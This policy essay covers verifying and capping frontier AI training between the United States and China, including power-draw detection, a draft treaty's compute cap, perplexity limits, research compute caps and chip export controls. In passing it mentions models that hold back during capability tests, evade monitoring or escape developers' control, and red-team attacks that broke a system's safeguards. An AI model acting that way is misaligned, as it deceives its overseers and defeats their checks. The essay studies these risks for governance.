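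To check that a log is true, inspectors can repeat part of the work. They pick a stretch of training at random, load the snapshot saved at its start, run the same data through the same code, and compare the result with the next snapshot. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes doing this in a sealed facility with no outside connection, so that the model and data could not leak. Repeating a calculation does not always give exactly the same numbers, so inspectors have to allow some difference, and a cheater could try to hide false work within it. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

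Repeating declared work also can't show that the chips did nothing else. That is where a power meter helps, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work a meter would fail to rule out. In simplified form,

most hidden work = (uncertainty in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

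Suppose a data center declares 100 units of work, each of which could use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. The energy used for cooling and other overhead is uncertain by 10 units, and each unit of hidden work uses at least 1 unit of energy. Inspectors relying on an energy meter could miss up to (0.5 × 100 + 10) ÷ 1 = 60 units of hidden work. If they repeated some of the declared work and narrowed its energy use to between 1 and 1.05 per unit, they could miss at most 15.

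Real chips leave more room for hidden work than this example when the power meter is the only check. In measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that the power reading could leave room for hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. Under the most favorable restrictions, including the right to repeat declared work, the room for hidden work fell to 5.9 percent of declared capacity. If the same margin held at Colossus 2, it would equal the full speed of about 87,000 H100s, enough for 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take them more than three and a half years, so a high threshold is much easier to police than a low one.

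Meter readings can also show the rhythm of training. Thousands of chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data center that had declared only inference. Its method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise tested hid training in most five-minute periods, but a full day of observation still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small trials, the disguise also meant that training needed roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result. No one has yet tried the method on a real data center, where other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

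### Visits and informants

When the records, meters and satellite images disagree, someone has to visit the site. Under Daley's agreement, the secretariat would request managed access, meaning a visit whose route and equipment the two sides have negotiated. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then escalating to a focused investigation, closer monitoring of the suspect chips, a temporary pause and partial penalties. These steps would have to be quick, because at a site that can finish a large run in 20 days, two weeks of argument over who may enter would use up most of the warning time.

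People who know about a secret training run may report it even if instruments miss it. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. The chances wouldn't be independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, and a state determined to cheat would choose its staff carefully. Whistleblower programs are still among the few checks that could begin without new technology, provided informants have a safe way to report. Inspectors could also interview engineers separately and look for contradictions.

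Informants can matter a great deal, but no one can plan when they will come forward. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons program for years. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) recounts that outsiders learned the truth only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

### Pilots and trials

Most of this equipment exists only as designs, simulations or small prototypes. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of the chips' computations. The firm also reports that in July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

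*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes how the startup Lucid Computing plans to test monitoring equipment against deliberate attack. Lucid is fitting the equipment to two servers, with sixteen H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, how they are being used and which model they have loaded. The institute's team will then try to defeat it without telling Lucid beforehand how, and the results will be published even if they are bad. Lucid also wants to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent.

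Lucid allows 18 months and acknowledges that the result will not be good enough for a treaty. No one knows how to scale such a system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and it would not cover undeclared chips. Lucid also cites a status report by Amodo that grades several necessary pieces as "not on track", including physical security and confirming that network taps are properly installed. Both firms stand to benefit if governments want verification, so the problems they admit are more informative than their stated goals.

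In a newer trial, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 hosted by Amodo. Kimpson recorded only the workload the owner had declared and treated anything different as suspicious, so inspectors using this approach don't have to anticipate every way an owner might cheat. In an earlier experiment with a similar sensor, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead trained a program on examples of both training and inference. The program told them apart from each other and from other work with 97 percent accuracy.

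Over a day of testing, the sensor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. But a real training run would set off thousands of neighboring sensors at once and keep setting them off, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms.

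Kimpson also found that if the owner secretly trained a model while inspectors were making their reference recording, the sensor could later miss hidden training and give no sign of the fault. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and regularly run known training to check that the alarm still worked. The trial used a single chip and one very small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector, whereas a government's would. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent change of plan.

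### Why proof exposes secrets

Even perfect instruments would leave the trade-off between proof and secrecy, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is so rare. They model two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other watches. The watching state needs enough access to catch cheating early. Call the least it can accept *m*. But access also reveals weaknesses that it could exploit in a war or an arms race. Call the most that the inspected state can safely allow *M*. An agreement that relies on such access is possible only if

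*m* ≤ *M*

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the second limit would disappear. The model predicts that the two states could then always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because enough inspection would make trust unnecessary. On this account, distrust prevents arms control only when the inspections needed to verify compliance would also reveal other secrets.

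In their bleakest example, Iraq had no banned weapons by 2003 but had obstructed inspectors at Saddam's palaces and at the office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to want access, because that office had also hidden the weapons programs. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to refuse. American officials took his refusal as a sign of hidden weapons.

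Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because spies could easily count them. They did not limit aircraft, since only intrusive inspections could have shown whether factories were building airliners or bombers. Britain opposed such inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run so low that the head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". China could have a similar reason to conceal how few advanced chips it has.

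A data center is easy to see, but its purpose can be hard to tell, since the same cluster may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons program. Daley takes two questions about such technology from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023): whether outsiders can distinguish its military from its civilian uses, and how deeply it is integrated into civilian industry. An inspector confirming the size of a run might also learn how fast the country could assemble computing power in a crisis, where its supply would break down, and how a leading laboratory trains its models. Coe and Vaynman would expect this risk to be greater in China, where the state keeps more secrets, than in the United States, where private companies own most data centers and journalists write about them. But American companies have some of the most valuable training methods to lose.

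Better technology does not necessarily ease the conflict. Daley's second warning is that AI tools that can detect a prohibited run can also extract more information from harmless records. A series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Combined with satellite images, hiring notices and shipping records, the reports could show when its next model is due. The inspected country must also consider what a future system could learn from data the inspectors have stored.

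Fear of spying therefore leads a government to release less data, which makes its rival less sure that the government is complying. The rival's skeptics then demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. A better sensor can reduce the rival's doubt, but it can also give the inspected side more to worry about. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor could leave less room for agreement.

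### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both governments accepted that seismology alone could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but neither had derived its number scientifically. If instruments left 100 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would have a 3 percent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven would have a 7 percent chance. Real inspectors would choose better than that, but no calculation could establish that seven visits were safe and three were reckless.

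The dispute was about how much doubt each government would tolerate and how much spying Moscow would risk to reduce it. They also disagreed on other points, including how to conduct the visits. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

Daley's third warning draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of such arguments. Scientists can measure how large an explosion must be for instruments to detect it, but politicians decide whether that is "adequate". Opponents of a complete test ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but supporters stressed that it was also difficult and could easily be exposed in other ways. In *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019)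 argues more broadly that treating arms control as a mostly technical way to stabilize deterrence neglects the political relations between the countries involved.

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because intrusive inspections are dangerous. If inspections were harmless, a government could accept enough of them to satisfy its hawks. This seems too optimistic for AI. Because no system will detect every hidden run, a senator who opposed any agreement with China could always describe a smaller or better disguised one. But Coe and Vaynman are right that such objections would be much weaker if allowing more access were harmless.

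For training runs, the counterpart of three or seven would be the size of the smallest undeclared run that inspectors must be able to detect, the required probability of detecting it, and the number of days allowed for doing so. The two governments would do better to agree on these numbers before either accuses the other of a violation.

### Slowing the loop

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Inspectors should receive an answer to the agreed question and be technically unable to collect much else, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what they took and kept. The best precedent is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, American officials proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors roaming American factories. In the second round, they proposed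 intensive inspection of a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both governments signed the treaty knowing that this would miss some violations.

Nobody has demonstrated an equivalent for AI. Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but the research did not test a whole system against a hostile state. Cankaya and colleagues designed a cable device that would release only hashes, but someone would still have to examine the underlying records in a facility that both countries trust. Baker and colleagues write that monitoring equipment could become a tool of control, especially if it can also switch chips off. They would require several parties to approve any such action.

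Daley also wants independent teams with disclosed funding to attack proposed systems under rules agreed in advance. They would publish error rates but keep the methods of evasion secret. Skeptics would then have to dispute a measured result. Lucid's testbed is an early version of this, but it has only one small system and no Chinese participation. Daley notes that seismologists took two decades to prepare the way for the nuclear test ban, and he wants AI testing to proceed in much shorter cycles. National or unofficial exercises could start before any negotiation.

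Some risk would remain even if all the instruments worked, because models can gain new abilities by spending more computation on each answer, without a new training run to declare. The threshold would also need regular revision as training methods improved, and each revision could reopen the argument about access.

Coe and Vaynman's history suggests beginning with what each side can already see. The naval treaties and the first limits on strategic missiles succeeded without inspectors because spies or satellites could do most of the checking. Satellites could also do most of the checking for a list of data centers above 100 megawatts, so the list would reveal little that a rival could not already find. The two governments could then give advance notice of training runs at those sites, at first allowing no access beyond a power meter. That would be weak proof, but it would give both governments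 a record of declarations to compare with what they later learned.

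## A mutual cap on frontier training

A mutual cap would set a size that no training run in either country could exceed. Declaring a run in advance warns the rival but does not limit the run's size, so it is not enough if the danger is the model itself, which might escape its developers or give one country a lead that the other would fight to prevent. Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a cap. The most complete plan is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which also explains how to find existing chips.

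### The draft agreement

The treaty, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. An executive council would govern the agreement and could change these thresholds. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, partly because a small council can act quickly, but it could later admit other countries with leverage over AI.

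AI chips would have to be kept in monitored facilities, except in groups with no more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each H100 ran at 40 percent of 10^15 FLOP per second, 16 of them would need almost five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, so a university could own that many with little risk of breaking the ban. But they could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so compliance with the duty to seek approval for medium-sized runs would depend partly on honesty.

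People could keep using existing models in the monitored facilities. The draft also makes exceptions for specialized systems, such as the software in self-driving cars.

### How low the cap is

Developers passed this cap some time ago. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24.

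The largest runs exceed the cap by much more. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the cap. The leading American companies don't publish the figures for their 2026 models, but the size of their data centers gives a rough ceiling. If Colossus 2 spent three months on a single run at 40 percent of its rated speed, it would reach the cap in 28 minutes and perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in total. The biggest runs of 2026 are therefore probably between several hundred and several thousand times the cap.

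Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider a cap that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, inspectors would have to control what people run as well as what they train, which would require much more intrusive checks. Waiting would also let chips spread to more places.

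These reasons rest on Scher and colleagues' belief that superintelligence (in a narrower sense than the Trump administration's) would probably escape human control if anyone built it with current methods. Researchers do not know how to align such a system (make its goals match what people intend). Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far more than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry. A reader who puts the chance at one in ten thousand will find the cap far too strict.

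Scher and colleagues add that a halt would also reduce other dangers, including AI that makes it more attractive for a country to strike first. They are right, but those dangers alone would hardly justify a limit below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. A cap near the size of today's largest training runs could do much to calm the fear that a rival might suddenly gain a permanent lead, and it would be easier to police than a lower one.

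### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues are unusually frank about their draft's drawbacks. The world would give up the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades. Companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments would gain powers over chips and researchers that an authoritarian could abuse. On this last objection, Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

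They also concede that the United States would lose its technological lead. Since both countries could keep their existing models, American companies would start with better ones. But both countries can easily train up to 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would not renew that advantage. A cap just above the largest American run could preserve the American lead for a while, because American companies could stay at the limit while Chinese companies, with fewer chips, worked their way up to it.

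A mutual cap binds both sides equally, so it passes that test for mutual risk reduction. It also addresses the motive for preventive attack that Jervis described, because a government that trusts the cap has less reason to fear what its position will be in a year. However, the draft's enforcement provisions could create a new motive for attack. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against anyone working toward superintelligence, and could then disrupt the work by other means. If those means included sabotage or bombing, enforcing the agreement could start a war.

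### Why a fixed cap weakens

The cap limits the amount of computation, but developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months

value of the allowance = cap × 2^(*t*/*h*)

measured in FLOP at the original level of efficiency. With a halving time of eight months, two years contain three halvings, and a fixed cap buys 2^3 = 8 times as much. The draft uses a slightly faster rate, a threefold fall each year. That corresponds to a halving time of about 7.6 months, and the cap would buy nine times as much after two years.

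The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It is probably still the best available figure, but it is a weak one. The study gave a range of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time. At 22 months, two years of progress would roughly double the effective compute the cap allows, and at 2 months it would multiply it by about 4,000. A 2-month halving time is hard to believe as an average over two years. The data also predate most of the models that companies now sell.

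At the threefold rate, developers would have needed about 15 months after DeepSeek-R1's release to match it with 10^24 FLOP. The cap may therefore already allow a model as good as R1, and it would allow one as good as Grok 4 in early 2031.

To keep the ability of AI models constant, the council would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. In a little over four years, the cap would fall to 10^22 FLOP, an amount of training that 16 unmonitored H100s could do. Later, ordinary home computers could do banned runs too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

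Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. A council that met every year to lower the cap could not have prepared for that jump.

Changes in how developers train models weaken a cap further. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its parameters to favor whatever worked. Developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that these models brought a one-off jump in performance and have since improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities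 progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its combined index of ability began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning would still count toward a cap on total training compute, but developers could get more ability from the same allowance. The cap would also have to cover all the compute ever used to develop a model. Otherwise a company could take a model it had trained before the agreement and keep improving it in small, legal steps.

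Inference is harder to cap. Suppose a company spent its whole training allowance on a model with 70 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, the model would need about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP to write each token (a word or piece of a word). Writing text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at 4 percent of its rated speed, Colossus 2 could run about eight million copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second. None of that would count as training. A cap would free chips for this use, since companies could no longer use them for large training runs.

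### Limiting research as well

The draft would restrict research that produces better algorithms. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no alternative, because AI could keep becoming more capable through better methods if only compute were limited. The ban would cover work that advances AI toward superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to check, such as ways of training one model on many scattered computers. In runs between the two thresholds, developers could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had broken the research ban.

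*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban. But it also reports that about half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that needed fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

However, small experiments are not enough by themselves. Engineers in the industry report that many ideas that do well in small trials fail in large ones, and that the benefit of some of the most important improvements varies with scale. Someone who wanted to be sure a new method worked would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to notice.

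People may be easier to watch than computers. Scher thinks a few thousand to tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. An agency could interview them and protect those who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI whistleblower might need asylum for their family as well as money.

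Companies with the necessary skills and equipment would face closer supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at AI companies. Researchers could register permitted projects in advance and submit papers for review before publication. An AI system could check a company's code and report only whether it had found a violation, though inspectors would need to know that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tampered with it. Scher also lists measures that would be unpopular among scientists, such as lie detectors and sting operations, and accepts that some may prove undesirable.

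Outlawing the research might curb it more than inspections would. Scher informally guesses that making it a crime would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. If progress slowed in proportion, the halving time would rise from 7.6 months to at least six years. That assumption is generous, since the people who continued would include some of the most determined. Still, even if some research continued, a ban could keep a cap useful for much longer.

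Such a law would meet strong resistance in the United States, where the First Amendment protects scientific publication. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which requires nuclear weapon designs to be kept secret. In 1979 the government used that law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. AI researchers share far more of their work than nuclear weapon designers did.

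AI systems may also soon do most AI research. Copies of a model are much harder to find than people with rare skills, and some could run on ordinary computers. But Scher notes that few people would raise privacy objections to an inspector reading everything a machine does.

### Capping ability instead

Since compute is a poor guide to ability, an agreement could limit ability directly. Employees of leading AI developers have added to the pressure for this. In July 2026 more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter did not specify what those tools should measure.

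On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

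OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly backed the idea. He called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while" and wrote that shared limits would help keep AI safe and under control (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

### What perplexity measures

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To test it, researchers show it text it has not seen before and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

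log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*) ÷ *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. It would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. A perfect predictor of a text would score zero, but nobody knows how close to that a model can get, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

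*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's figures, which begin at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, that range includes the value for a coin toss, about 0.693. Pachocki does not present this as a limit, and Stanciuc notes that he does not say where the first limit should be.

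The range may not be far away. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

Pachocki acknowledges a gap in his argument, writing of the abilities that might appear in this range, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A threshold in FLOP has the same weakness, because a government can't tell from either number whether the model can break into a power grid.

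Perplexity can even rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 in 90 percent of cases and 0.3 in the other 10 percent, where it gives a wrong token a higher probability. Its log-perplexity is about 0.58. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in 95 percent of cases and 0.00001 in the other 5 percent. It makes half as many errors, but its log-perplexity is worse, at about 0.68. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that a more confident model must also be sufficiently more accurate to get the better score.

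### Why scores from different companies don't compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage of computer code equally well, and the sum in the formula, before dividing by *N*, is 91 for both. If the first company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model scores 0.91, the same as GPT-4. If the second company's splits it into 130, its model scores 0.70 and appears to have reached Pachocki's range.

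Davidmanheim points out that this is close to the real situation, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit on perplexity per token would stop Anthropic first, even if its models were no better. A simple fix is to divide by the number of characters instead, which gives both companies in the example the same score. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy.

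Companies also test on different text. OpenAI used code from its own unpublished software. Anthropic has published a curve for its models too, but Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company used its own data and units. Even the points on OpenAI's curve may not be fully comparable with each other, because OpenAI may not have corrected for a change after GPT-4 in how it divided text (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

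A common test would need text that no company had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could prepare such a test fairly easily. Testing would be harder between the United States and China. A test set written by one government would favor models trained on similar text, and a tester from either country would need access to the other's most valuable models.

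### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to using pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) as a limit.

The most important problem with a limit on loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, with scores on a combined index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same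 loss, although o3 scored 22 points higher.

OpenAI's record supports this objection. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became far more useful. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed most of the models that followed until early 2026.

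Kaplan also thinks companies could easily get around a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable as before. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never wrote the letter Z could be very capable but have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to tell from honest changes in method, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

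He still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic says it trains models in thousands of practice environments, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could slow the growth of models' abilities and still make each new model more dangerous.

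In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked at 19 downloadable reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. If the pattern held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into later training. Halving the speed would still help a government that needed time to repair its networks.

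Kaplan would track loss, along with how capable finished models are, how well they evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer than compute to what governments fear, but most of them require a finished model to test. A company can calculate compute before a run begins. Engineers can watch loss fall during training and could stop when it reached the limit.

Compute is also a better measure for an agreement between governments because inspectors can estimate it from chips, power and time without access to the model. To use a perplexity score, they would need either that access or trust in whoever reports the number, and a rival could learn from the score how far ahead the other side is. Pachocki's proposal makes more sense as a promise among companies under one government, where an auditor can examine the training data and a court can punish lies.

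### Limiting the compute used for research

Several of the critics would rather limit the inputs to AI research than the results of training. Under a cap on runs or perplexity, companies would keep discovering better algorithms and saving them for later. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these unused methods, or that a company could use them to catch up very quickly once the limit ended. They would still support a perplexity limit, because a delay can be worthwhile even if faster progress follows.

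In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an alternative, a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64 percent to 19 percent and moves the chips to serving customers and to safety work. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare this cap with a rule that companies may use only models above a certain age for AI research, and they slightly favor the cap.

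| What the rule limits | When the figure is known | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in a training run | Before the run | Better algorithms, or more inference |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | A deliberately worse score, or more reinforcement learning |
| Ability of the finished model | After training | A model that holds back during the test |
| Share of compute spent on research | While the research is going on | Research labeled as something else |
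| Age of models used for research | When researchers start using them | Secret use of a newer model |

Both limits on research inputs would depend on knowing how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any such rule fails if a company can do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. He would therefore begin with regular reports on how each company uses its compute, checked by outside auditors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of the company's own compute allocation, and measures how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents.

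These reports would suit Washington better than a treaty because the US government could require them without China's consent, and American negotiators could later offer something already tested. A limit on the share of compute would be less even-handed, however, because American companies have far more chips, and 15 percent of their compute could exceed everything a Chinese competitor owns.

### How a cap would end

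A cap also needs a rule for raising or ending it, and arms control offers little guidance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight treaties and similar agreements, from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None specifies how its members would know that it had served its purpose, though most set out how a country can withdraw.

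That omission matters less for nuclear weapons, which few people expect to become safe. An AI cap would block something many people want, and its supporters mostly describe it as temporary. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting theirs once alignment researchers had years of success behind them and agreed on which methods worked. They would also want strong controls against misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. Countries could disagree about whether these conditions had been met, and the country losing more from the cap would probably be quicker to conclude that they had.

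Finke shows how hard it is to write a better condition for lifting the cap. A treaty could require a model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful material, but testing can miss weaknesses. In one experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty could instead require a period without AI incidents, but an opponent of lifting the cap could cause one. A council of experts could decide when to lift the cap, but governments might weigh unemployment or military risks differently and resent being bound by the council's decision.

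Finke recommends imposing the cap first and writing the conditions for relaxing it later. The 1985 ozone treaty is a partial model, because its members first agreed to study the problem and adopted binding limits two years later. But he thinks AI moves too fast to leave it unrestricted during the study. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

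If research limits failed and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, each FLOP would be about 243 times as effective after five years. Removing the cap in one step would then cause a huge jump in AI ability, and companies expecting that date would have prepared for it. Finke envisions raising the cap gradually instead. Doubling it every six months, for example, would take about five years to raise it from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

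The default after five years also favors whichever country is more eager to resume training, because that country can simply refuse every proposed condition and extension. Continuing the cap unless both countries agree to change it would remove the incentive to refuse, but it would make governments more reluctant to sign.

Finke would let a member withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest anyone has built a large AI data center so far is about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction started could resume training in time to stay ahead. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier models, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

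Four months' notice would be uncomfortably short between the United States and China. The naval treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, which Japan gave in December 1934, and shipyards needed years to build battleships once the limits ended. A country leaving an AI agreement would already have its chips. It could spend the four months preparing data and code, then complete a run of 10^27 FLOP at a site like Colossus 2 in about 20 days. The other country would have to start preparing on the day it received notice, whatever the stated reason.

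## What becomes of US chip export controls

The United States already limits how much AI China can train by restricting the chips China can buy. These controls limit only one side, and officials justify them by the need for American superiority. Policymakers seeking to make both countries safer would have to decide whether to keep the controls, based partly on whether they make war more or less likely.

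### What China may buy

The basic terms date from January 2026 and appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. It sorts chips by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The bureau will consider sales of chips with a TPP below 21,000. AMD's MI325X is just under that limit at 20,900, while Nvidia's B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, is well over it at about 36,000.

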